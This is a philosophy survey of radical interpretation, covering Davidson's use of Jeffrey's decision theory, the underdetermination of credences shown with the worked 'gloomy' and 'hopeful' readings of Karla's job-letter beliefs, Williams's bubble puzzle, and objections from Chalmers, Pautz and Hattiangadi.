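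Davidson liked the idea of starting from preferences but could not use Ramsey's gambles. As Rabinowicz (2002) explains in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, every gamble has the form "A if C, B if not C", and a person choosing between gambles responds to what these descriptions mean. Someone who doesn't yet know Karla's language therefore cannot offer her a gamble.

### Ranking the news

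In 1965 the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a decision theory without gambles. In this theory, an agent ranks propositions by how much she would like to learn that they are true. Suppose Karla has applied for a job and is waiting for a letter that will offer her the job (X), reject her (Y) or put her on a waiting list (Z). Her credences in these are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and their utilities for her are 2, −1 and −2/3.

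The utility of "A or B", where A and B cannot both be true, is the average of their utilities weighted by her credences:

> u(A or B) = [P(A)u(A) + P(B)u(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

The news that she has not been rejected therefore has a utility of (0.3 × 2 − 0.3 × 2/3) / 0.6, or about 0.67. The news that she will get one of the three letters, which she already knew, has a utility of 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0. Jeffrey's theory gives every certain proposition a utility of 0, so a proposition with a utility above 0 is good news and one with a utility below 0 is bad news.

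The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem that suits this theory. The theorem's conditions concern only a ranking of propositions. For example, if A and B exclude each other and Karla prefers A to B, "A or B" must not rank above A or below B. When a ranking meets all the conditions, Jeffrey's formula yields exactly that ranking from some assignment of credences and utilities.

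For Davidson, the great advantage of this theorem was that the things ranked can be sentences instead of propositions, because they can be anything that combines through "and", "or" and "not" in the way propositions do.

### Davidson's unified theory

In the version of radical interpretation Davidson had worked out by 1974, the interpreter started from the sentences a speaker holds true. This is not enough to interpret sentences about things nobody can see. Davidson thought that for these we need to know what the speaker counts as evidence for what, and so we need degrees of belief. If we have tentatively taken one of Karla's sentences to mean that there is a patter on the roof and another to mean that it is raining, her degree of belief in the second ought to rise when she accepts the first.

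Davidson, in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, denied that we can analyse belief, desire or meaning in terms of the other two. His interpreter therefore works out all three together:

1. Observe which of any two sentences Karla would rather have true, without knowing what either means.
2. Find the word or phrase in her language that means "not both".
3. Use the representation theorem to work out a credence and a utility for each sentence, still without knowing what it means.
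4. Use charity to assign meanings, by comparing her credences with what is happening around her and with one another.

"Not both" matters because logicians can define "and", "or" and "not" in terms of it. The interpreter can use Jeffrey's theory to recognise it. Write A|B for two of Karla's sentences joined by some unknown connective. If the connective means "not both", then A|A means "not both A and A", which amounts to "not A". A|(A|A) then means that A and its negation are not both true, which is certain whatever A means. All sentences of the form A|(A|A) should therefore tie in Karla's ranking. Unless A ties with them too, A and A|A should be on opposite sides of them, because when A is good news its negation is bad news. "Neither … nor" would fail this test because it would make A|(A|A) a contradiction, and Jeffrey's ranking excludes contradictions.

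Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, raise a problem for the first step by asking how an observer could tell whether Karla picks a sentence because she wants it to be true or because she thinks it is. Rabinowicz also noticed that Bolker's theorem requires more propositions than any language has sentences, since an infinitely long list could include every sentence of a language but not all of those propositions. Rabinowicz concluded that it is "strongly questionable" whether anyone could work out meanings, beliefs and desires from attitudes to sentences alone.

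### One ranking, two sets of beliefs

Even if both problems had solutions, the theorem would not single out Karla's beliefs, as Jeffrey knew. Any credences and utilities that fit her ranking can be replaced by others that fit it equally well. For a suitable number *c*, P(X) becomes P(X)(1 + *c* · u(X)) and u(X) becomes u(X)/(1 + *c* · u(X)) for every proposition X. With *c* = 0.25, Karla's credence in an offer changes from 0.3 to 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45, and its utility changes from 2 to 2/1.5 = 4/3.

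| | Offer (X) | Rejection (Y) | Waiting list (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloomy reading: credence | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Gloomy reading: utility | 2 | −1 | −2/3 |
| Hopeful reading: credence | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Hopeful reading: utility | 4/3 | −4/3 | −0.8 |
| Credence × utility, on both readings | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |

The new credences still add up to 1. Karla thinks a rejection likelier than an offer on the gloomy reading and an offer likelier than a rejection on the hopeful one. Yet she ranks every possible piece of news in the same order on both:

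| News | Utility, gloomy reading | Utility, hopeful reading |
|---|---|---|
| Offer | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Offer or waiting list | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Offer or rejection | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| One of the three | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting list | −0.67 | −0.80 |
| Waiting list or rejection | −0.86 | −1.09 |
| Rejection | −1.00 | −1.33 |

The order stays the same because u/(1 + *c* · u) increases with u as long as 1 + *c* · u is positive for every proposition. In Karla's case, any *c* between −0.5 and 1 meets this condition, so her credence in an offer could be anything between 0 and 0.9.

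Offering her bets on the letter would not help. In Jeffrey's theory a bet is another proposition, such as "an offer comes and I win £10, or no offer comes and I lose £10". If we include such propositions in the ranking, we can transform her credences and utilities for them too, and the order again stays the same.

The ambiguity has a limit. The transformation changes a proposition's credence by *c* times the product of its old credence and utility, so credences in propositions that are neither good nor bad news stay the same. If Karla doesn't care how a coin lands, her credence in heads is the same on every reading.

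Hattiangadi and Stefánsson overlook a related limit. They claim that the interpreter can't tell which of two propositions Karla thinks likelier, provided that neither implies the other and that the product of credence and utility isn't close to 0 for either. Their example pairs "It will snow in London and I will have a successful career" with the same proposition about Copenhagen. But if Karla doesn't care where it snows, the two have the same utility, so the transformation multiplies both credences by the same factor and cannot reverse their order. The example works only if she does care. Suppose her credences are 0.20 for London and 0.21 for Copenhagen, with utilities of 1 and 0.6. With *c* = 0.25, the credences become 0.25 and about 0.24. Their general claim is too strong, but the job letter shows that the problem is real.

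### The trilemma

Decision theorists have devised several ways to single out one set of credences, though not for radical interpretation. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that none of these methods can help an interpreter who knows only the physical facts, because every existing theorem leaves the person's beliefs underdetermined, does not apply to real people, or requires facts that the interpreter cannot have.

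Jeffrey's theory leaves beliefs underdetermined, and this affects Davidson's account of meaning. Suppose Karla holds a sentence true when her credence in it is above 0.5. On the gloomy reading, she does not hold true the sentence that in fact means she will get an offer. With *c* = 0.5, her credence in that sentence is 0.6, so she does hold it true. An interpreter who tries to make the sentences she holds true come out true therefore starts from different data depending on the reading. It is also unclear whether 0.5, or any other fixed number, is the right threshold. People who are almost certain that their lottery ticket will lose often won't say flatly that it will, but they will say flatly that they won't buy a holiday home in the Bahamas next year.

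Lewis's preference for natural properties doesn't help choose between the two readings, because both are about the same letter and the same job, and a credence of 0.3 is no more natural than one of 0.45.

One way to remove the ambiguity is to require that Karla's utilities have no upper or lower limit. With *c* = 0.25, for example, a prospect with a utility of −5 would get a negative credence, because 1 − 0.25 × 5 is below 0. A bad enough prospect rules out any positive *c*, and a good enough one rules out any negative *c*, so only *c* = 0 is left. But few people seem to have limitless desires, and it would be very odd if having beliefs required them. The decision theorist James Joyce thinks such desires are irrational because of the St Petersburg paradox. In one version, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player receives 2ⁿ units of utility if that happens on toss *n*. Each possible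 *n* has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so it adds 1 to the expected utility. The total is infinite, so the player should give up any finite prize for a chance to play.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage obtained unique credences by placing stronger requirements on people's preferences. He treated an act as a rule that assigns a consequence to each state of the world, and required a person to have preferences among *all* such rules. If the states are rain and sunshine, and the consequences are getting soaked, staying dry under an umbrella and staying dry without one, there are 3² = 9 acts, including one that gets Karla soaked in the sunshine. Three of the acts are constant, meaning that they have the same consequence in every state. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu showed in 2018 that two constant acts are enough, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think even two are too many. If Karla thinks a meteorite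 might soon kill everyone, a constant act must have the same consequence in that case as it would if humanity survived for another 200,000 years. No such act is possible, and she would hardly have preferences about acts she thinks are impossible.

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory describes how people actually choose between risks, including many of their departures from expected utility. But an interpreter who uses it can infer "decision weights" from Karla's choices without learning which credences lie behind them. The theory also assumes that people simplify a problem before they choose, and the interpreter usually can't find out how Karla simplified it without asking her.

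Joyce gets unique credences by adding facts about which of two propositions a person is more confident in. In Karla's case, one such fact could be enough. If a box holds ten tickets, three of them red, and she doesn't care which one someone draws, her credence in red is 0.3 on every reading. If she is exactly as confident of an offer as she is of red, her credence in an offer is also 0.3, so *c* is 0 and the gloomy reading is correct. But in Joyce's theory, facts about confidence can't be derived from facts about preference. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that an interpreter who knew the facts about confidence would already know part of what radical interpretation is supposed to discover.

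Richard Bradley proposed adding preferences among conditionals instead. Karla may prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. Enough preferences of this kind determine her credences uniquely. We can find out whether she would choose chicken with white wine over beef with beer, but that doesn't show which *conditional* she prefers, and it is hard to think of a choice that would. Davidson's interpreter could offer her the two sentences, but would first have to recognise her word for "if". The test for "not both" identifies only connectives that form sentences whose truth depends only on the truth of the sentences they join, and Bradley's "if" isn't one.

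Hattiangadi and Stefánsson do not rule out that a future theorem could do better, but they think it "foolhardy" to hope for one, citing Lewis's credo that a constraint must be missing as an example of that hope. They argue that the theorem's conditions would have to be weak enough for everyone who has beliefs to meet them, yet strong enough to determine what those beliefs are.

### Being describable as having a credence

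Even a theorem that yielded unique credences would face another objection. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg pointed out in 2011 that representation theorems show only that a person *can be described* as having certain credences and utilities, which doesn't imply that the person has them.

Lyle Zynda had illustrated the difference in 2000 with a rival description. He multiplied each credence by 9 and added 1, so that Karla's credence of 0.3 becomes 3.7, and her confidence runs from 1 for what she thinks impossible to 10 for what she thinks certain. These numbers do not obey the laws of probability, but with an altered rule for combining them with utilities, they yield exactly the same preferences. The theorems do not rule this description out, because they cover only descriptions that use probabilities and expected utility.

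An interpretationist can answer that having a credence is nothing more than fitting the right kind of description. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson accept that the objection loses its force against someone who holds this view. Zynda's numbers are also fairly harmless, since they leave the order of Karla's confidence unchanged. The gloomy and hopeful readings are more troublesome because both use probabilities and expected utility, yet they differ on which letter she thinks is more likely.

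### Elliott's reply

Elliott argues that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson have attacked a theory that Lewis never held. In a 1993 letter Lewis did call the project of recovering probabilities and utilities from choices "a common source for Davidson and for me". But Elliott holds that Lewis took from it the idea that actions fit beliefs and desires, not the claim that preferences are enough to determine the rest. Elliott finds that claim nowhere in Lewis's work, and doubts that it is part of common sense, as Lewis's principles have to be. He traces it to mid-twentieth-century behaviourists who were too impressed by Ramsey's and Savage's uniqueness results. He thinks the theorems support the opposite conclusion, because preferences determine beliefs only under unrealistic conditions.

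Elliott also distinguishes conforming to a decision theory from meeting the conditions of a theorem about it. Karla's ranking of seven pieces of news fits Jeffrey's theory, because some credences and utilities produce it. But it does not meet the conditions of Bolker's theorem, which requires propositions that can be divided into more specific ones without end. A person can conform to the theory without meeting the theorem's conditions, so Lewis never had to suppose that ordinary people meet them. This defends Lewis against Rabinowicz's point about numbers, but not Davidson, because Davidson's interpreter uses the theorem itself.

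Inferring preferences from choices is another problem. Economists often assume that Karl prefers one option to another if he would choose it when those were his only options. Elliott imagines Karl cycling along a path when another cyclist comes towards him in the wrong lane. Karl would most like to change lanes. Failing that, he would rather carry on, and let the other cyclist go round him, than stop. If he couldn't change lanes, he would have to find this out, and he might then suppose that the other cyclist couldn't either. In that case he would stop. His choice would not reveal his actual preference, because the restriction that forced it on him would also have changed his beliefs.

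For this reason Elliott's Lewis considers what Karl would do given different evidence as well as different options. This provides more information, but it doesn't decide between the two readings of Karla. Suppose she learns that she has not been rejected. Her credence in an offer rises to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 on the gloomy reading and to 0.45/0.7, or about 0.64, on the hopeful one, but on both she still prefers an offer to the waiting list. The two readings would also agree about her preferences if she learned anything else. After learning E, she ranks propositions as she previously ranked their conjunctions with E, and the readings agree about all of those earlier rankings.

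### Where the trilemma does damage

The trilemma refutes the idea that a person's preferences are enough to determine what they believe. This is a problem for Davidson, who relied on Bolker's theorem for the credences he needed before he could assign meanings. Economists who treat credences as a convenient summary of choices can accept this result, because they never claimed to describe anyone's mind.

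Davidson could accept the extra indeterminacy and compare it to temperature scales again. Rawling complained that no formula converts one interpretation into another the way multiplying by 3 converts yards to feet. This case has a formula, but unlike a change of scale, it can reverse the order of two of Karla's credences.

He might do better to start with sentences whose truth Karla doesn't care about, because every reading gives her the same credences in those. Many remarks about passing birds and the colours of other people's coats could be of this kind. Charity might then settle what the words in these sentences mean, and the interpreter could use those meanings to understand sentences about jobs and letters that contain the same words. Given what Karla has seen of the job market, one value of *c* could then make much better sense of her than the others. The interpreter would be relying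 on charity to determine her credences, which the theorem was supposed to provide before charity was needed.

Lewis is in a better position because his interpreter never relied on preferences alone. Suppose Karla has read that of the last 100 applicants, 30 received an offer, 40 a rejection and 30 a place on the waiting list. Lewis's Principle of Charity favours the gloomy reading, since we would arrive at roughly those credences if we reasoned from this evidence by our own inductive method. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the interpreter can't apply the principle without already knowing what Karla's evidence is and what she believed before she had it. Elliott replies that Lewis did not need to settle these things first, since he defined experiences, beliefs and desires together by their causes and effects. This reply defends the order in which Lewis proceeded, but it doesn't show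 that only one interpretation will satisfy all his principles.

So Charity has to break a tie left by the Rationalization Principle, which requires Karla's attitudes to make sense of what she does. Charity also has to be fairly precise. With *c* = 0.1, Karla's credences in an offer and in a rejection are both 0.36, and with any higher *c* she thinks an offer is more likely. A principle that requires only *roughly* the credences her evidence supports can settle which letter she expects more only if 0.36 is too far from 0.30 to count as roughly right.

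## The bubble puzzle and the constraints proposed since, 2013–2022

The gloomy and hopeful readings of Karla differ over which letter she expects, but on both, her beliefs are about the same letters. In 1983 Lewis described a more extreme rival interpretation, on which a person believes in a world quite unlike ours. He called two possible worlds equivalent if Karl receives the same evidence and behaves the same way in both. Any ordinary world is equivalent to worlds in which everything Karl never observes is chaotic or horribly nasty. Lewis claimed that we can take a sensible interpretation of Karl, swap the credences and utilities it gives to equivalent worlds, and explain everything he does just as well.

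Lewis gave this argument only a paragraph. Robert Williams (2016) developed it in *Representational Scepticism* and named it the bubble puzzle. He found that Lewis's version works on one theory of rational choice but fails on the theory Lewis held.

### Karl and the seesaw

Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of his reach. If he hits the near end, the notes will fly up and he can catch them, so he hits it. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich and thinks he lives in a normal world, where hitting the seesaw will make him rich.

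On the rival interpretation, Karl thinks the world is normal only in a bubble that extends a few hundred miles around him. Beyond it, he thinks, nothing behaves as we expect, or there is nothing at all. He wants to be rich in a world like that, and doesn't care whether he is rich or poor in a normal one.

| | Ordinary interpretation | Bubble interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the world is normal everywhere | 0.99 | 0.01 |
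| Credence that it is normal only nearby | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Utility of being rich or poor in a normal world | 10 or 0 | 0 either way |
| Utility of being rich or poor in a bubble world | 0 either way | 10 or 0 |
| Expected utility of hitting the seesaw | 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9 | 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 |
| Expected utility of not hitting it | 0 | 0 |

The expected utilities are identical, although the two interpretations disagree about almost the whole universe.

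Karl's lack of surprise at finding Peru where the map shows it does not rule out the bubble interpretation, because the bubble's extent depends on where he goes. For each possible world, Williams defines the bubble as the part of that world that settles all the evidence Karl ever receives there and everything he does. If Karl flies to Peru, his bubble includes Peru. On the bubble interpretation, he is confident that there is a Peru if he goes there and that there isn't one if he stays at home, so nothing he finds on arrival will surprise him.

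The size of the bubble also depends on what we count as evidence and action. When Karl sits in a windowless room, the bubble may end at the walls. When he looks at the night sky, it must reach the stars if we say he sees the stars themselves. If his evidence consists only of sensations and his actions only of efforts of will, the bubble shrinks to Karl himself.

### What Williams proved

Williams sorts the possible worlds into cells. Two worlds share a cell if no evidence Karl could receive and no action he could choose would distinguish them. A normal world therefore shares a cell with its bubble twin. A cell's credence is the sum of Karl's credences in its worlds, and its value is the average of those worlds' utilities, weighted by his credences.

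Williams proved that if two interpretations agree about the credence and value of every cell, they recommend the same choices to Karl whatever he learns. The proof has two steps:

1. In Jeffrey's decision theory, the value of an action is the average of the values of the cells in which Karl performs it, weighted by how likely each cell is if he does. The interpretations agree about all these numbers, so they agree about the value of the action.
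2. New evidence rules out whole cells and raises Karl's credences in the remaining ones by the same factor. It doesn't alter the balance of credence among the worlds inside a cell, so the value of each remaining cell stays the same, and the interpretations still agree.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many possible worlds, that Karl's credences obey the laws of probability, and that learning does not change how much he values any complete world. It also assumes that he becomes certain of whatever he learns, but Williams shows how to relax this. Suppose Karl glimpses something in poor light and ends up with a credence of 0.9 that it is a dagger. His new credences are then a weighted average of those he would have if he were certain that it was a dagger (weight 0.9) and those he would have if he were certain that it wasn't (weight 0.1). Interpretations that agree about his credences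 in both of those cases therefore also agree about his new credences.

One possible way out is for an experience to directly set Karl's credence that distant space is empty, since his evidence would then separate normal worlds from their bubble twins. Williams imagines a friend's testimony having this effect. But it is more natural to say that Karl's immediate evidence is what the friend said, and the friend says the same words in the bubble twin.

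The proof also explains why Ramsey and Savage seemed to infer so much more from a person's choices. Their theorems require preferences among a vast range of options, including some that nobody could actually choose, such as whether a fly on Alpha Centauri dies. We can only act on and observe what is local, and this doesn't determine what we think about everything else.

If nothing further constrains interpretation, there is no fact about whether Karl thinks about distant stars or only about surroundings that make it look as though there are stars. Williams calls this conclusion *representational scepticism*. Its defenders can grant that there is a world beyond our experience but deny that we can think about it. The eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley avoided it by holding that ordinary objects consist of ideas. On his view, no two possibilities differ only in what lies outside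 experience, so there are no twins to swap. Williams prefers to follow Lewis's credo and look for a missing constraint.

### Choosing by news or by effects

Jeffrey's theory is a form of *evidential* decision theory, which values an action by how good it would be to learn that one had performed it. *Causal* decision theory, which Lewis defended in 1981, values an action only by what it might bring about. The theories disagree about Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand pounds. A reliable forecaster has put a million pounds in the closed box if they expected you to take only that box, and has left it empty if they expected you to take both. Evidential decision theory favours taking only the closed box, because that would be better news, while causal decision theory favours taking both, because that gets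 you a thousand pounds more whatever the closed box contains.

To calculate an action's causal utility, we divide the possibilities into backgrounds that the action cannot affect. We then average the action's utility across these backgrounds, weighting each by Karl's credence in it. We use the same weights for every action.

Suppose Karl is a finance minister deciding whether to announce a tax, and that hellfire surrounds the normal part of a bubble world. The table, adapted from an example of Williams's, gives a credence and then a utility in each of its first four rows.

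| | Original | One pair swapped | Both pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world, tax | 0.49, 10 | 0.01, −100 | 0.01, −100 |
| Normal world, no tax | 0.49, 0 | 0.49, 0 | 0.01, −50 |
| Bubble world, tax | 0.01, −100 | 0.49, 10 | 0.49, 10 |
| Bubble world, no tax | 0.01, −50 | 0.01, −50 | 0.49, 0 |
| **Evidential utility of tax / no tax** | 7.8 / −1 | 7.8 / −1 | 7.8 / −1 |
| **Causal utility of tax / no tax** | 7.8 / −1 | −45 / −25 | 7.8 / −1 |

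When we swap only the two worlds in which Karl announces the tax, announcing it becomes strong evidence that he is in a bubble world. His credence in the bubble is 0.98 if he announces the tax and 0.02 if he doesn't. Under evidential decision theory, this good news is a reason to announce it. But announcing the tax does not cause a bubble, so in the causal calculation each background has a weight of 0.5 whatever he does, and on that calculation he should keep quiet. If Karl does announce the tax, anyone who accepts causal decision theory can therefore reject this interpretation.

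Lewis's sketch allowed us to swap any pair of equivalent worlds, so it did not work by his own theory of choice. He had admitted that it left out the causal side of choice, and had guessed that this didn't matter. Williams showed that the guess was right if we swap whole kinds of world. The last column of the table swaps the normal and bubble backgrounds completely, as the seesaw example already did, and both utilities return to their original values. The method requires only that any evidence Karl might have and anything he might do are possible against either background, and bubble worlds are designed to meet this condition.

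Causal decision theory does leave an interpreter less freedom, because it requires us to keep the backgrounds apart. The evidential theory would also let us move all the credence in a cell to one of its worlds, or spread it evenly among them. But even on the causal theory, nothing in Karl's choices shows which background is the normal one.

### What could exclude the bubble

Lewis's own answer was naturalness. Williams thinks it is much harder to apply to beliefs than to words, unless beliefs have word-like parts, because a ranking of properties doesn't automatically rank the possibilities someone takes seriously. Weatherson mentions a belief that illustrates the difficulty, that all emeroses are gred. Suppose an emerose is an emerald examined before 2100 or a rose not examined by then, and a thing is gred if it is green and examined before 2100, or red and not examined by then. Both properties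 are very unnatural, but anyone with good evidence that all emeralds are green and all roses red could reasonably believe that all emeroses are gred. An interpreter who penalized beliefs for involving unnatural properties would have to penalize this one too.

Another answer is to require *substantive rationality*, which means having the attitudes that one's evidence and reasons support. *Structural rationality* is only coherence among attitudes, and Karl has it on the bubble interpretation, where he is consistent, learns correctly and acts in ways that serve his aims. But nothing he has seen supports the belief that the world ends a few hundred miles away, so an interpreter who has to make him substantively rational must reject the bubble interpretation. This requirement is close to Lewis's Principle of Charity.

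*Source intentionality* is content in perception and action that is fixed before anyone interprets beliefs and desires. It rules out interpreting Karl as seeing a heap of leaves when he sees banknotes. But it doesn't solve the bubble puzzle, because the description of the case already includes what Karl sees and does, and the rival interpretation is still consistent with it.

Adam Pautz suggested in 2013 that this source is conscious experience. When a tomato looks red and round to someone, this gives them a reason to believe that something red and round is there, and a terrible pain gives them a reason to want it to stop. The best interpretation attributes attitudes that respect these reasons. How things look cannot exclude the bubble by itself, because it gives Karl no reason to believe anything about places he has never seen. An interpreter still needs some standard for reasoning beyond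 experience.

| Constraint | What it excludes | Does it exclude the bubble? | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Contents built from properties like grue | Only if we can extend it from properties to whole beliefs | An objective ranking of properties |
| Substantive rationality | Attitudes that evidence and reasons don't support | Yes | Facts about what justifies what |
| Source intentionality | Mistakes about what Karl perceives and does | No | A separate theory of perception and action |
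| Conscious experience | Attitudes that ignore how things look and feel | Not by itself | An account of how experience gets its content |

### Thermostats, tomatoes and sentences

Williams combined several of these constraints in a 2020 book, *The Metaphysics of Representation*. A summary with the same title (Williams 2021) describes the book's theory as having three layers.

The bottom layer covers perception and intention, using an idea from the philosopher Karen Neander. A thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room warms. A certain bend represents a certain temperature because the strip's function is to bend that way at that temperature. Similarly, a state of Sally's visual system represents that something red and round is in front of her if its function is to occur when such a thing is there. An intention, by contrast, represents a hand movement if its function is to cause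 that movement.

Williams does not extend this account to beliefs and desires. Sally may believe on good evidence that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow, and then it falls down. Harry wants world peace and doesn't get it. Neither has malfunctioned, yet the wall's standing did not produce Sally's belief, and Harry's desire did not produce peace. In the middle layer, therefore, the content of a person's beliefs and desires is fixed by the interpretation that makes the person most rational, both structurally and substantively, given what they perceive and do.

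Pautz (2021) illustrates this with Sally, who lived before there were languages. She sees a ripe tomato and picks it. Her action would make sense if she believed it was a tomato and wanted a tomato, or if she believed it was a chunk of mud and wanted to eat mud. The first interpretation is more rational because she has good reason to believe that it is a tomato and none to believe that it is mud.

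The top layer is language, which Williams explains much as Lewis did, by conventions among people who already have beliefs and desires.

In this theory, the preference for natural properties follows from the requirement to make people rational, so it is not a separate constraint. On a twisted interpretation of Sally's concepts, like the one on which "Rome" refers to an area south of Rome, she explains what she observes by gerrymandered properties that are no good for explaining anything, and this makes her less rational.

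Imogen Dickie tested this with a world in which red balls always turn upwards, but only because a demon hits them with a tennis racket on a whim. Colour explains nothing there, so it is unclear why Sally should be more rational if she is thinking about red rather than some twisted substitute. Williams (2021) answers in *Reply to Critics* that she has reasoned well from misleading data. A good explanation has to be simple, fit the data and use properties of a kind that can explain things, but it need not be true. This seems right about Sally. It also means that a property's fitness to explain cannot depend on whether it explains anything in her world.

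### Chalmers on overkill

In *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, David Chalmers objects that Williams uses more than he needs. We know that enough source intentionality would settle what people think, so Chalmers asks why Williams stops just short of enough and then adds substantive rationality to settle the rest.

Suppose Sally can see for 100 metres. Her vision represents some things as one metre apart, and she can take this at face value and judge that they are. Her concept of a metre then gets its content from her vision. She can use the concept to think that there is something 200 metres away, beyond her bubble. If she accepts that thought, we cannot interpret her as believing that there is nothing beyond it. Chalmers's solution needs perception and thought to have parts that stand for particular relations, but Williams already assumes something similar about human thought.

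Williams replies that biological function may not give those parts such definite contents. Two things are a "schmetre" apart if they are one metre apart in a place that Sally or her ancestors have perceived, or two metres apart anywhere else. Whenever things one metre apart have caused the relevant state in her visual system, or in an ancestor's, those things were also a schmetre apart. It is therefore unclear how the state's function could be to respond to metres and not to schmetres. Williams offers this as a worry rather than a proof, but it is a serious one. The definition of a schmetre works like that of "grue", with places instead of dates. To exclude schmetres, Chalmers needs a preference for natural relations, or an account on which consciousness fixes the content of perception, and either addition would remove much of the theoretical economy he had gained.

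Chalmers also doubts that substantive rationality has anything to do with what makes a state a belief. We can easily imagine people with no morals, and can interpret them when we meet them. It is only a little harder to imagine someone who reasons against induction and expects the future to be unlike the past. But it is hard to form a clear picture of an agent who accepts "if it rains, the match is off" and "it is raining" but regularly concludes that the match is on.

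This is less damaging than it looks, because Williams asks for the most rational interpretation available, and even on that interpretation a person may reason badly. Imagine a man who trusts a bridge less each time it holds his weight, and after a hundred safe crossings refuses to set foot on it. We could make his reasoning normal by attributing to him a growing desire to stay on his own side of the river, but then we might have to explain that desire, along with his willingness to take the ferry. The interpretation on which he reasons badly may be the best one available. Elliott describes the presumption of rationality in folk psychology as defeasible in this way.

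The objection is stronger in the case of someone whose odd beliefs never show. Suppose a woman behaves exactly as we do, on the same evidence and with the same kinds of inner states, but believes there is nothing beyond the horizon and cares only about worlds like that. Chalmers's remarks suggest that we can imagine her. Williams must say that she is impossible, since an interpretation on which she agrees with us would always be more rational. Anyone who finds her easy to imagine will think that Williams has dismissed the bubble puzzle without solving it, but they must then explain what her belief consists in.

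Chalmers's remaining complaint is about naturalism. Williams explains belief partly by facts about which beliefs and actions are justified, and he openly treats these as additional to the physical facts. Chalmers replies that a naturalist must then explain rationality in non-normative terms, which is "a huge task in itself if it's possible at all". He would rather rely on validity, the property of inferences that never lead from truth to falsehood.

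The complaint is compatible with Lewis's claim that the physical facts settle what Karl believes. If it is a general truth that certain evidence justifies a certain belief, that truth holds for both Karl and his physical double, so the two still cannot differ in their beliefs. But Lewis hoped to explain how a purely physical world comes to contain beliefs, and Williams explains this only to someone who already understands how such a world comes to contain good reasons.

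On Chalmers's alternative, *inferentialism*, a concept gets its content from certain key inferences, as "and" does from the inference from "A and B" to "A". Williams agrees about "and" and several other concepts. But inferentialists still need a general way to identify the key inferences for every concept a thinker could have, including *cat* and *carburettor*. Williams says he has no such method and doesn't need one, because on his theory the correct interpretation is the one that makes a person most rational overall.

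### Pautz on experience, hidden machinery and large numbers

Pautz accepts the general shape of Williams's theory but thinks it leaves out consciousness. He argues that how a tomato looks to Sally depends only on what happens inside her, and that the look by itself gives her a reason to believe something round is there. But on Williams's account, the content of her perception depends on its function, and therefore on facts outside her, such as how her visual system evolved.

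Suppose that by chance, particles in an otherwise lifeless universe formed a perfect copy of Sally. The copy's states would have no history and so, on most accounts, no functions. Pautz's argument implies that if something looked round to her, she would have a reason to believe that it was round. Williams denies this. He admits that it is hard not to attribute content to the copy's experience. But it is also hard not to think that her reddish experience is *supposed* to be a response to red things, and that thought is mistaken if she has no functions. He also admits that he has no theory of consciousness, so he does more to show how to resist Pautz's claim than to give a reason to reject it.

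Pautz next objects to the book's requirement that each of a person's beliefs correspond to a separate inner state, which Williams had used to exclude Block's machine with its list of stored replies. Pautz imagines an early human whose behaviour and experience are just like another's, but whose brain is a network that we can't divide into such states. If you switched every hour between this kind of brain and one with separate states, you would notice nothing. It is hard to believe that you would lose all your beliefs one hour and regain them the next.

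Williams conceded this point and revised the theory so that an interpreter should use whatever format suits the creature. If it thinks in something like sentences, we assign contents to the parts of those sentences, and if it thinks in something like maps, we interpret the maps. We then choose the most rational interpretation in that format. Williams still holds that hidden machinery can matter. He describes a version of Block's machine that has all of Sally's conscious experiences but uses an enormous table to look up which action follows each experience. He thinks it would be as stupid as the original. Pautz excludes Block's machine because it isn't conscious, but that reason doesn't apply to this version.

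The revision does not obviously help with another of Pautz's examples. Suppose you think in inner sentences, and for ten seconds the inner words for red and green swap places throughout your brain. Everything looks the same to you, and you say and do what you would have done anyway. If each inner word keeps the content that makes best sense of your whole life, then during those ten seconds you believe that grass looks red. Pautz finds this incredible, and it is hard to disagree.

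Pautz's last objection is that some beliefs require a public language. Sally, who has no such language, could not believe that there are at least 1,920,762,973 people on Earth. If something in her brain made her scratch her head whenever exactly that many grains of sand lay in front of her, we would not conclude that she knew how many grains there were. Pautz proposes that people have simple beliefs in the way Williams describes, but have sophisticated ones by accepting sentences of a language they share with others.

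Williams holds that such beliefs are possible without language. He imagines a shepherd without language who remembers each sheep entering a pen and shuts the gate after the eleventh. The number the shepherd wants in the pen changes with the flock. With a vastly better memory, the shepherd could do the same with millions. Both verdicts may be right, because the shepherd's judgement draws on many memories and combines with changing desires, whereas Sally's brain mechanism has one trigger and one effect.

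### Weighing the constraints

Each of these proposals adds a criterion for judging interpretations. In *Radical Interpretation and The Aggregation Problem*, Hattiangadi (2020) argues that this creates a new difficulty for Lewis. An interpretation may do well by one criterion and badly by another, so we need a way to combine the criteria into an overall verdict. A famous theorem about voting suggests that there may be no acceptable way to do this.

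Suppose we score three interpretations of Karl out of ten on three constraints:

| | Charity | Rationalization | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation A | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| Interpretation B | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Interpretation C | 2 | 6 | 9 |

Each constraint we add here leaves us with more candidates. If Charity is the only constraint, A is the best interpretation. If we add Rationalization, we can discard C, because B beats it on both constraints, but we have to choose between A and B. If we also add Naturalness, C becomes a candidate again, because it beats each of the others on at least one constraint.

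We cannot choose an interpretation by counting the constraints on which each does better. A beats B on two of the three constraints, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so every interpretation is beaten by another.

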